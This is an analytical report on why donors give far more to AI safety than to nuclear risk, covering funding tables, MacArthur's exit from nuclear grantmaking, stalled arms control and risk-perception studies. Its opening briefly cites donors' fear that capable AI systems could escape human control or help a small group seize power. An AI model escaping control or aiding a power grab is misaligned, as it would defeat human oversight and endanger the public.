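# Why AI risk now attracts more philanthropic funding than nuclear risk

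## How much money each risk receives

For decades, foundations and wealthy individuals have funded work to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, an event that kills a large share of humanity. They focused first on nuclear war. The Ploughshares Fund, a California grantmaker, dates from 1981, Carnegie Corporation of New York began a programme called "Avoiding Nuclear War" in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation followed in 1984 (Longley, 2020, *Carnegie Corporation of New York Among Nuclear Security Funders*). Donors took up advanced artificial intelligence (AI) much later. Two of the longer-running AI funders, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, started in 2017 and 2019. These donors fear that highly capable AI systems could escape human control, help people build weapons of mass destruction, or let a small group seize power. By 2025, they were giving more than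 ten times as much as donors focused on nuclear war.

AI safety funding means grants to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI. These grants pay for technical research into keeping AI systems under human control, work on law and policy, and training people to do both. The category excludes general AI research and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. Nuclear risk funding means grants to universities, think tanks and campaign groups that work on arms control, nonproliferation (keeping more countries from getting nuclear weapons), disarmament, deterrence policy and managing crises between nuclear-armed states. It excludes grants for nuclear energy.

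AI risk receives more money than nuclear risk from philanthropy, but less from governments. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts US spending on civilian work to reduce nuclear risk (arms control, safeguards on nuclear material, threat reduction) at about $2.3 billion a year. Longview advises large donors and runs funds for both causes. The United States also plans to spend about $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the next decade. Several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI models. The best public figure for the British one, the AI Security Institute, is for its Alignment Project, a research fund that pools a little over £27 million from the institute and a group of companies and foundations. This figure doesn't show what the institute spends on salaries or testing, but its whole budget would have to be dozens of times larger than the fund to match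 the American nuclear figure.

Philanthropy is therefore a small part of the nuclear total, perhaps a fiftieth of what the US government alone spends on civilian risk reduction. Its defenders argue that it pays for different things. In *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (2022), Alexandra Toma, who ran the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of grantmakers, compared the $42 million a year of private money that she expected to remain after the MacArthur Foundation's exit with the $63.4 billion a year that the US government spent on nuclear matters. She argued that governments pursue national security in a narrow sense, so independent research, public education and advocacy need a funder who is free to disagree with them. AI also needs independent funders, because the companies that build the systems employ many of the people who study their dangers.

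Company money is the hardest to compare. In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Spread evenly, that is $50 million a year, as much as all donors give to nuclear risk in a good year. The companies closest to nuclear weapons are defence contractors, whose political spending has aims other than reducing nuclear risk. Lockheed Martin spent $12.8 million in 2020 on lobbying about defence in general, according to Toma.

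### Nuclear risk funding

The Peace and Security Funders Group and Candid, a nonprofit that collects data on foundations, keep the main record of nuclear grants. They publish it as a printed report, the Peace and Security Funding Index, and as an online database, the Peace and Security Funding Map. Recent yearly totals also appear in *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question written in about 2022 on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. These totals presumably come from the map, since the map's data would settle the bet.

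The printed reports give lower numbers for the same years. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2019) counts $48.1 million for nuclear issues in 2017, across 203 grants, where the copied series has $72.9 million. The figures differ most for 2018. Longley reported $37 million from the Index, while *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy* cites $51.9 million from the same Index and $81 million from the evaluation firm ORS Impact. An earlier edition, Foundation Center and the Peace and Security Funders Group's *Peace and Security Funding Index* (2016), gives a starting point of $29.8 million in 2013.

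| Year | Series copied from the map | Other counts for the same year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | $29.8M |
| 2016 | $45.9M | – |
| 2017 | $72.9M | $48.1M |
| 2018 | $83.7M | $37M, $51.9M, $81M |
| 2019 | $49.8M | – |
| 2020 | $33.5M | – |
| 2021 | $27.2M | – |

Some of the spread comes from how grants are counted. The 2016 edition excluded grants from one listed foundation to another to avoid double counting, but it credited the full value of each grant to every issue the grant touched. A $500,000 project on nuclear weapons and cyberattacks therefore added $500,000 to the total for each, which inflates the nuclear figure. The figure is also reduced by vague records, since more than half of the nearly 2,000 grants in that edition were placed in categories called "Other", often because they lacked a clear description.

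The map probably also differs from the printed reports in a larger way, by counting government grants. Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group describe it as a live tool whose data include the United States government. *Nuclear Weapons Are an Ever Present Danger*, a Chronicle of Philanthropy article from autumn 2022, cites the map for the claim that less than 1 per cent of peace and security funding in 2021 went to nuclear issues. If $27.2 million was less than 1 per cent, the map's total for 2021 exceeded $2.7 billion, more than ten times the $240 million that Longley gives for the Index in 2018. Foundations are unlikely to have increased their giving tenfold in three years. The map's nuclear figures may also include some government grants, which would make the peak of 2017 and 2018 partly an artefact.

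The low figure for 2021 may also be too low because funders report late. The Index published in 2019 covered grants made in 2017, so a 2021 total copied in 2022 could easily have been missing grants. Foundation counts also miss organisations funded by other sources. GiveWell's *Nuclear weapons policy* (2015) reported that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the largest groups in the field, had a budget of $17 million to $18 million and did not get most of it from foundations.

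The trend in nuclear funding is less doubtful than the amounts. In every source, funding is lower after 2020 than in the late 2010s, and the field had shrunk once before then. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994.

Toma's total of about $47 million, which still includes MacArthur's grants, is the most useful figure for a typical year before the latest fall in funding. She does not say which years it covers, but they are probably 2014 to 2020, because the accompanying figure of $15 million for MacArthur is an average for that period. Estimates for the years since differ. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, puts the total at about $30 million a year after MacArthur's withdrawal, while Longview's own page, updated in 2026, puts it at about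 $45 million a year worldwide.

Toma's arithmetic suggests why both estimates can be reasonable. Subtracting MacArthur's $15 million from $47 million leaves $32 million, close to the Founders Pledge figure. Toma expected a shortfall of only about $5 million, because Longview planned to bring in some $10 million a year of new money. That money was slow to arrive, and by December 2022 Longview was looking for new funders for the programme. New funding has since filled part of the gap. In April 2025, Carnegie, Longview, Founders Pledge and other donors set up a consortium with $10.2 million to spend over two years. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium's first call drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million out of more than $68 million in proposals that the funders considered promising.

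Longview adds that less than half of the $45 million goes to the work most relevant to catastrophic risk. The AI safety total by definition includes only work on catastrophic risk, so the comparable figure for nuclear philanthropy is less than $23 million a year.

### AI safety funding

No equivalent of the Index exists for AI. The closest is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which lists the main funders individually. Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, is itself on the list. The figures below are from the 1 November 2026 edition, and the last row gives the column totals.

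| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Public grant lists for 2025; a plan for all catastrophic risks for 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | A guess from $130M of grants in preparation in June 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A staff member's post; a hiring page since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is a ceiling for all its causes |
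| Astralis Foundation | – | $100M | A target in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Expected size of a first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | An estimate; private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | An announced programme; an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Running totals, extended to a full year |
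| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | about $10M | €50M promised over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Platform records, extended to a full year |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | A grants database; an estimate |
| Sum | about $566M | about $1,850M | |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and funded mostly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, supplies 72 per cent of the 2025 total, so an error in its figure matters more than errors in all the others. Manifund reached that figure, $409 million, by adding two of Coefficient's funds. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund gave $324.3 million. The other fund, which gave $85 million, covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its grants have little to do with AI. Excluding it entirely lowers the 2025 total to about $481 million.

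Other errors make the total too low. Coefficient's public lists are incomplete. It says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and training new people, which is more than the total listed for its main AI fund. The table has no 2025 figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of which may fall in that year. Manifund also leaves out the $7.1 million that the Future of Life Institute gave in 2025. The listed totals also change. Coefficient's general catastrophic-risk fund showed $97 million for 2025 in mid-September 2026 but $85 million by 1 October, apparently because staff had changed the dates or categories of some grants.

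The 2025 figures include a modest amount of double counting. For example, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its grants that year through Manifund's platform, so the same dollars appear in two rows. A few rows are close to guesswork. Manifund's grants database itemises only 9 per cent of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated lifetime giving. After corrections in both directions, a fair range for 2025 is about $480 million to $600 million.

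The figures in the 2026 column are much less certain. Coefficient plans to allocate its $1 billion to catastrophic risks of every kind, including pandemics, and has not published the share for AI. Its two public lists showed about $287 million for the year by autumn, but they omitted some very large awards, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an extrapolation, and by November the foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it had described in June. Without the Coefficient and OpenAI Foundation figures, the 2026 total is still about $600 million, more than 13 times Longview's figure for nuclear risk.

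According to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025), its nuclear security programme is the largest remaining donor in the field, having made over 600 grants in four decades, worth a little more than $160 million in total, not adjusted for inflation. Coefficient's one grant to Resolution was worth about as much as all of those grants combined.

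### When AI overtook nuclear risk

AI risk was receiving more philanthropic funding than nuclear risk by 2023 at the latest. No one has published comparable year-by-year figures for AI, so this date comes from adding up individual funders' totals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reports $33 million for 2023 and $41 million for 2024, most of it for AI. The Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024. Together they gave about $38 million in 2023, already above the $30 million estimate for nuclear risk, and about $46 million in 2024, slightly above even Longview's higher estimate. Neither sum includes Coefficient, by far the largest AI donor.

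AI safety funding probably overtook nuclear funding a couple of years before that. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it has organized about $216 million in gifts and grants since 2019. Subtracting its totals for 2023 to 2026 leaves about $43 million for the first four years, or some $11 million a year. Including the Long-Term Future Fund brings this to roughly $16 million a year. The copied series has $27.2 million for nuclear issues in 2021, so Coefficient would have needed to give only about $11 million to AI safety that year to make up the difference, a small sum for a donor of its size. It would have needed to give much more in 2018, when the various counts put nuclear funding anywhere from $37 million to $84 million. An overtaking around 2020 or 2021 fits these numbers best, and the fall in nuclear funding contributed to it.

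### Rising AI money and falling nuclear money

AI risk received $566 million in 2025, about 19 times the $30 million for nuclear risk. Most of this gap would exist even if donors had not left nuclear risk. Had nuclear funding stayed at its earlier average of $47 million, AI risk would still have received about 12 times as much. The decline in nuclear funding therefore made the ratio about 1.6 times as large.

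In dollars, the fall in nuclear funding explains even less of the gap. The $17 million fall is about 3 per cent of the $536 million gap in 2025. If nuclear funding returned to its 2018 level, the highest in the copied series, the ratio of AI to nuclear funding would still be nearly 7 to 1. If Longview's figure of $45 million for nuclear funding is right, the ratio in 2025 was close to 13 to 1, and nuclear funding has declined little.

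Most of the gap between AI and nuclear risk funding comes from growth in AI funding. The reasons donors left the nuclear field therefore explain only a small part of it, unless the money or people that left moved to AI.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many of the donors in the AI table choose causes by a method common in effective altruism, a movement that compares causes by the good a marginal dollar does. The method breaks the question into parts. Importance is the size of the problem: how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Tractability is how much extra money can be expected to reduce the problem. Neglectedness is how little people already spend on the problem relative to its size. In the usual formal version the three multiply together:

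good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor, neglectedness, is proportional to one over current spending. This reflects diminishing returns, since the best opportunities tend to be funded first. An extra $1 million raises nuclear philanthropy by about 3 per cent if the total is $30 million, and by about 2 per cent if it is $45 million. It raises AI safety philanthropy by less than 0.2 per cent. On neglectedness alone, the next philanthropic dollar should go to nuclear risk. Someone who uses this method and still gives to AI must believe that AI's importance or tractability is greater by a factor of 12 to 19, or must count resources differently. If government money is included, an extra $1 million adds only about 0.04 per cent to the $2.3 billion that the US government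 spends on civilian nuclear risk reduction. Whether to include it depends on whether private grants fund work that governments could do, and Toma argues that much of it is work they could not or would not do.

Writers and donors have offered six explanations for the gap. Arms control between the great powers has stalled, so nuclear grants seemed to achieve little, and the MacArthur Foundation, long the field's largest donor, left. Donors and foundation boards see AI as a new problem and nuclear weapons as an old one that other people are handling. The danger from AI may have grown faster than the danger from nuclear war, in which case donors are responding to a real change in risk. Published estimates of the chance of human extinction are higher for AI than for nuclear war, and donors who care most about extinction act on them. The largest AI donors belong to networks of advisers, friends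 and institutions that grew out of effective altruism, which made AI a priority before large sums were available. Finally, much of the new philanthropic wealth comes from the technology sector, where donors know AI at first hand. Some, such as the OpenAI Foundation with its stake in OpenAI, hold fortunes that AI created.

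## Stalled arms control and the funders who gave up on it

Nuclear grantmakers often set goals that only governments can reach, such as a new treaty limiting warheads. When governments stop negotiating or abandon existing agreements, evaluators can't find a path from the grants to the goal, and foundations move their money elsewhere. The clearest case is the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in early 2021 that it would leave nuclear work. The Hewlett Foundation had already left.

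Stalled treaties could have widened the gap between AI and nuclear funding in two ways. Funders who left have reduced the nuclear total, but the fall so far equals only about 3 per cent of the 2025 gap. The stall may also have discouraged donors who had never funded nuclear work, including those who now give hundreds of millions of dollars to AI safety. This second effect would matter far more, but it depends on those donors having judged nuclear work less tractable than AI work.

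### MacArthur's bet on nuclear material

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades before making nuclear weapons the subject of a more ambitious "Big Bet" in 2015. A Big Bet is its name for a time-limited programme that aims at transformative change. MacArthur wanted countries to stop producing weapons-usable material and to eliminate their stocks. This material is highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and no country can build a nuclear weapon without it.

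The foundation hired the firm ORS Impact to assess the programme. Gienapp, Chew and colleagues (2020), in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis*, counted 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million. The plan was for grantees to write policy proposals, arrange talks between experts and officials from rival countries, and build up the field's expertise. Their work would help produce a stable "nuclear regime" (the treaties, institutions and habits of restraint that govern nuclear weapons) by 2025, which would then allow governments to negotiate a global agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030.

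When MacArthur drew up this plan, the trend was encouraging. Between 2010 and 2016, a series of Nuclear Security Summits led many countries to reduce or give up their nuclear material. Then Donald Trump won the 2016 election, and nuclear experts feared that he would abandon existing agreements. In 2017 MacArthur's board agreed to put more money into protecting the regime, but it largely kept the expected outcomes from that more hopeful time.

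Gienapp and colleagues sorted the programme's gains into three grades, following a scheme they credit to Liz Ruedy. A palliative gain slows a decline, such as by keeping American and Russian experts talking while treaties collapse. A stabilising gain prevents further decline. A transformative gain changes the direction of events for the better, as persuading a country to give up its plutonium would. Seven of the strategy's ten parts dealt with the regime, and the evaluators saw opportunities for transformative gains in only one of them, work with the US Congress. They saw such opportunities in all three parts that dealt with the material.

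In their work on the regime, grantees achieved some of the short-term results the plan expected. Their proposals reached senior congressional staff and officials, and their meetings kept channels open between rival governments. The evaluators graded most of these results as palliative. Few members of Congress engaged with nuclear issues, debate split along party lines, and grantees struggled to influence the president's top officials. Meanwhile, the United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the Treaty on Open Skies and the nuclear deal with Iran. The evaluators judged the regime considerably weaker in 2020 than at the programme's start.

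Work on nuclear material did better, at least within individual countries. Grantees contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a US decision to fund research on running naval submarines on low-enriched uranium. They also helped develop options for Japan's surplus plutonium and for long-term storage in Finland. Their proposals for international agreements made less progress, and governments never opened formal negotiations on a treaty to end production of material for weapons or on a moratorium on highly enriched uranium in Latin America.

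MacArthur had asked whether it had a "line of sight", or visible path, from its grants to its goals. Gienapp and colleagues found no clear path to a stable regime by 2025 unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its plan. They found no evidence of any path to an agreement by 2030. They could not say why progress had been so limited. The political climate might have been too hostile, their data might have been too thin to pick up the grants' effects, or the plan might have had gaps in its logic. A donor can improve a faulty plan, but a hostile climate lowers the return on almost any grant for nuclear diplomacy, at least for a time.

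### Why MacArthur left

Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the programme's final phase, gave the missing line of sight as the reason for closing it. But the MacArthur Foundation describes the ORS Impact report as one of several inputs to the decision, and warns against applying its findings to the wider nuclear field or to grantees' work in general. The warning is fair, because the evaluators tested whether one plan would meet two deadlines. A foundation could accept all their findings and still fund other nuclear work.

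Joan Rohlfing, the president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has given a different account of why MacArthur stopped funding nuclear work. A new president was reviewing all the foundation's priorities. Public interest in nuclear weapons had faded since the Cold War, and MacArthur's leaders and board knew less about the subject than they once had. At about the same time, the foundation's lead nuclear officer left for a senior job at another foundation. By mid-2020, Rohlfing says, no one inside MacArthur was championing the nuclear programme. The foundation could have replaced the failed bet with a more promising one, but it dropped nuclear work altogether and, according to her, never explained that choice. It turned to causes such as climate and social justice, and later also made grants on AI.

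Rohlfing had no part in the decision, and her organisation was one of the largest recipients of MacArthur's nuclear grants. But her account fills a gap in the official one, which explains why MacArthur ended this bet but not why it didn't make another. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) acknowledges that the programme ended earlier than planned, after the strategy review of late 2020, so the temporary nature of Big Bets does not fully explain why it ended.

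Other funders' decisions also support Rohlfing's view. Carnegie Corporation of New York faced the same governments and collapsing treaties but stayed in the field, and Longview set up a nuclear programme after MacArthur announced it was leaving. Stalled arms control was therefore not enough on its own to drive a donor out. At MacArthur, the poor results probably gave a board that had lost interest a respectable reason to leave.

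In *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, Michael Krepon objected to the test itself. He worked at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that depended on MacArthur and Carnegie to fund its arms control work. He argued that problems like nuclear danger need managing for decades, and that a grantmaker's successes are mostly things that didn't happen. He pointed out that MacArthur was leaving the nuclear field to make a large bet on ending homelessness, a problem that would also persist.

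His comparison with homelessness is good, but his test is too easy to pass. He counts each year without a nuclear war as a success for grantmakers, though many of those years would have been peaceful without any grants. His examples of particular achievements are more persuasive. As the Soviet Union broke up, academics at Harvard, Stanford and the Brookings Institution designed a plan for securing its nuclear weapons, and they came from a field that MacArthur and Carnegie had supported for years. An evaluator in the mid-1980s could not have traced a path from the grants to that plan, because almost nobody expected the Soviet Union to dissolve. Donors in this field are partly funding a group of experts who are ready when politics changes, and that benefit counts for little in a programme with a five-year deadline.

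By Toma's averages, MacArthur gave $15 million of the field's $47 million a year, or about a third. Rohlfing cites MacArthur's own estimate that it provided about 45 per cent of philanthropic funding for civil-society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States. If MacArthur was giving $15 million a year, a 45 per cent share would imply total funding of only $33 million, so the two estimates probably count different grants.

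MacArthur spent about $30 million more on what it called capstone grants as it left the nuclear field. Nearly $26 million of that went to four areas.

| Area | Purpose | Amount | Recipients | Evaluators' rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivate | Bring new people and organisations into the field | $5.5M | 13 | Mixed progress |
| Innovate | Challenge the theory of nuclear deterrence | $4.3M | 5 | Some progress |
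| Lead | Reduce the security risks of expanding nuclear power | $3.1M | 5 | Some progress |
| Preserve | Give flexible support to the field's core organisations | $12.8M | 10 | Good progress |

The rating for Preserve is generous, because all ten organisations tried to raise money elsewhere but fewer than half had found any to replace MacArthur's by 2024. Some grantees in the Cultivate group said that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. A funder who withdraws because progress is slow can delay later progress, since fewer people remain in the field to take advantage of a better political climate.

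### Arms control in 2026

The evaluators' forecast for 2025 has proved correct. The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START) was the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), the treaty allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 disrupted them further. The two countries extended the treaty in 2021, the year MacArthur announced its exit, and it expired in February 2026.

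Russia offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wasn't interested, because it wanted a better agreement that included China. China refuses to join, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. Russia insists that talks with Washington take British and French weapons into account, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026) quotes a Kremlin spokesman who complained in September that negotiations would take a long time and should already have begun.

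When Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no plans for arms control talks. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping prepare the way for the INF Treaty in 1987 and START I in 1991. A vague declaration can come shortly before real cuts, though in 1985 only two governments had to agree, and both had begun to want the same thing.

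The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is still in force. Under it, most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to disarmament from the states that have them. Its members meet every few years to review it, and ORS Impact's evaluators had thought these conferences and their preparatory meetings gave grantees their best chance of influence. The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had.

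The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) traces much of the deadlock to a sentence in the draft stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Negotiators had already weakened the text to win support, removing a direct call on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear non-proliferation talks fail*.

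The conference's president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure in a row disastrous. Goodman (2026) is less gloomy in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. A single regional dispute caused the deadlock each time, and he concludes that review conferences shouldn't focus on such disputes. Delegations still reaffirmed their support for the treaty, and the next review is due in 2031 (Việt Nam News, *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam's presidency concludes*, 2026). Three failed conferences are better evidence that governments can't agree on a text than that the treaty has stopped restraining them.

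A donor in 2026 nevertheless has good reason to expect little from grants aimed at a new treaty. Washington, Moscow and Beijing each set conditions that another rejects, and civil-society groups have little influence over any of them. The case against funding nuclear work is weaker when the work doesn't need governments to agree.

### Limiting a nuclear war after it starts

Founders Pledge divides nuclear projects into those that take effect before the first nuclear strike ("left of boom") and those that take effect after it ("right of boom"). Arms control, non-proliferation and peace campaigns are mostly left of boom. Work to stop a small nuclear war from growing, to end it, or to feed people afterwards is right of boom. Founders Pledge argues that donors have neglected the right-of-boom work.

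The argument is that donors should concentrate on preventing the largest wars. If a nuclear terrorist attack killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much, other things being equal. But nobody can say with confidence which grants would prevent such wars, because the world has too little experience of nuclear war to test theories about it. Founders Pledge's answer is to spread money across approaches that wouldn't all fail for the same reason, including some that would still help if prevention failed.

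It then searched the nuclear grants in the Peace and Security Funding Index and found that at most one-thirtieth of the money went to work on the period after first use, even counting doubtful cases. James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thought the real share was lower.

A neglected project is worth funding only if donors are avoiding it for bad reasons. Acton gives two that have nothing to do with whether the work would succeed. People on the left don't want to concede that a nuclear war might be controllable, since that could justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right don't want to look like Dr. Strangelove, the crazed strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film.

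Research grants may have no effect once a war begins, because a few leaders then make the decisions under extreme pressure, and leaders have often struggled to control escalation. Founders Pledge concedes that this is probably the biggest weakness in its case, but it expects some easy gains to remain because so few people have looked for them. It suggests studying how to keep a nuclear war with North Korea limited, and how governments could signal during a war that they want to stop. Critics also fear that planning for a limited war would make such a war seem winnable, and so more likely.

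The work may also be less neglected than past spending suggests, since governments would spend heavily once a war began. If the chance of a nuclear war in a given year were 0.1 per cent, and governments would respond with $1 trillion, their expected spending would be $1 billion, about 60 times the total that Founders Pledge estimates was spent on such work from 2012 to 2022. But much of the government money would arrive too late for research that takes years.

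Nobody has shown that work on limiting a nuclear war is tractable, but Founders Pledge argues that nobody has shown it to be intractable either, and that the stakes justify finding out. If Founders Pledge is right, donors who left the field because treaties had stalled judged nuclear risk by only one part of the available work.

Its list of grants adds up to about $15 million, though it may count some grants twice. About $11 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, under its former name, or from Good Ventures, the foundation of Coefficient's main donors. Nearly all of their money paid for research at Rutgers and Penn State on how a nuclear war would affect the climate and how people could grow food afterwards. Coefficient, the largest AI safety donor, was willing to pay for nuclear work when it was scientific research that didn't depend on a treaty.

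### The same test applied to AI

Much of AI governance relies on unenforceable promises. In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and 28 countries and the European Union signed a non-binding declaration at Bletchley Park in England. The EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to only one market. The great powers have agreed on even less. The Korea Times reports that in November 2026 Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, which is even vaguer than what the three leaders promised on nuclear risk. Funding for AI safety grew despite the weakness of these agreements.

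If a foundation had set out in 2020 to secure a binding global agreement on advanced AI by 2030, an evaluator in 2026 would struggle to see how it could succeed. ORS Impact's three grades would still make AI grants look better than nuclear ones, because they measure gains against the existing trend. Nuclear agreements are collapsing, so saving part of one counts as a palliative gain. AI had hardly any rules to begin with, so even a voluntary promise to test new models looks like movement in the right direction. A donor who cares about how much a grant reduces risk should value preventing a loss as highly as making a gain of the same size.

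AI donors can better defend their choice by pointing to the kind of work they fund. Most nuclear policy grants pay for papers, meetings and attempts at persuasion. Gienapp and colleagues attributed the disappointing progress partly to how little civil society can do beyond advising and making room for dialogue. Governments build and control nuclear weapons in secret, so if an outside researcher finds a way to make them safer, only those governments can adopt it. An AI company can adopt a new way of testing or controlling its models without waiting for a treaty, and outside researchers can do some of that work on models that anyone can download. Coefficient's large commitment to technical safety research fits this reasoning.

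AI companies still have to adopt the results of technical research, and competition discourages them from taking costly precautions, much as rivalry discourages governments from cutting their arsenals alone. A published method for controlling AI systems is the same sort of result as a published plan for disposing of plutonium. MacArthur's grantees produced many such plans, and the evaluators marked the programme down because they could not link the plans to a safer world. By that standard, AI research would also need evidence that its results change what companies build and that the change reduces the risk of catastrophe. The appeal of technical work also does not explain why donors increased their grants for AI law and policy, where progress also depends on governments.

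For tractability alone to explain the funding gap, AI risk would have to be 12 to 19 times as tractable as nuclear risk. Technical research may justify some of that difference, but the evidence from MacArthur's programme cannot be used to quantify it because the evaluators never estimated how much risk a grant removed.

MacArthur asked whether its nuclear grants would reach a stated goal by a stated year. Donors in the effective altruism tradition usually ask about expected value, so a small chance of preventing an enormous harm can justify a grant. Nuclear grants with a poor chance of success could pass that test too. Donors who accept long odds in AI research therefore can't justify avoiding nuclear work on the grounds that MacArthur saw no clear path to its goal. They would need to show that nuclear work has worse odds or lower stakes.

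## Perceived novelty and the foundations that changed subject

Donors may also prefer AI risk because it is new, in any of three senses. People may fear an unfamiliar hazard more than one they have lived with for decades. A foundation may want a subject it hasn't funded before, whatever the hazard. And a young field may have good projects that lack funding because few donors have reached it yet.

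Of the reasons a new field might attract a donor, only its unfamiliarity and the donor's wish for a fresh subject could be biases. A donor who enters a young field because it lacks money is applying the neglectedness test, which now favours nuclear risk.

The two possible biases predict different funding patterns. If unfamiliarity moves donors, money should arrive when an idea is newest and fall as people get used to it. If foundations tire of subjects, they should leave old ones even when the work is going well, and AI should be only one of several subjects they take up instead. The other explanations for the gap don't predict either pattern, because each depends on something particular to AI, nuclear weapons or the donors who chose between them.

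### How people judge unfamiliar hazards

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to use the risks a society already tolerates to infer how much risk it accepts. He compared the risks and benefits of common activities and concluded that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards with the same benefit, such as food preservatives. Psychologists in Oregon doubted that past behaviour shows what people want, so *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used questionnaires to ask people directly.

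*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes studies in which people rate how risky various hazards are and how risky they should be. People also rate each hazard's characteristics, such as whether they run the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how well they understand it and how much they dread it. Many of these ratings are correlated. For example, people who call a hazard voluntary also tend to call it controllable and well known. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical technique that replaces many overlapping ratings with a few underlying scales. Two scales appeared repeatedly, one for dread and one for how poorly people understand the risk. Several studies also found a scale for the number of people exposed.

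The best-known list had 30 hazards, including nuclear power but not nuclear weapons. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts mostly followed the expected number of deaths a year, while laypeople also gave weight to the potential for catastrophe and the threat to future generations. Nuclear power scored badly on both main scales, dread and unfamiliarity. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) mapped a larger set of hazards and placed nuclear war among the most dreaded, but on the better-understood side.

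AI might score high on both scales, so the two dangers would differ mainly in familiarity. But familiarity was barely related to how risky people thought a hazard was. Across the 30 hazards, its correlation with perceived risk was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation was 0.68 for dread, 0.71 for the severity of the consequences, and 0.24 for how well people thought science understood the risk. When the researchers compared individuals' ratings of nuclear power alone, the correlation with familiarity was almost exactly zero.

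These results make unfamiliarity a weak explanation for the funding gap. Nuclear war is among the most dreaded and severe hazards, so on this evidence people should still rate it as extremely risky after 80 years. The studies are an imperfect guide to philanthropy, because they measured opinions about risk and the participants had no money to give away. Still, perceived risk correlated at 0.81 with wanting a risk reduced, which is the closest thing in the data to a reason for giving.

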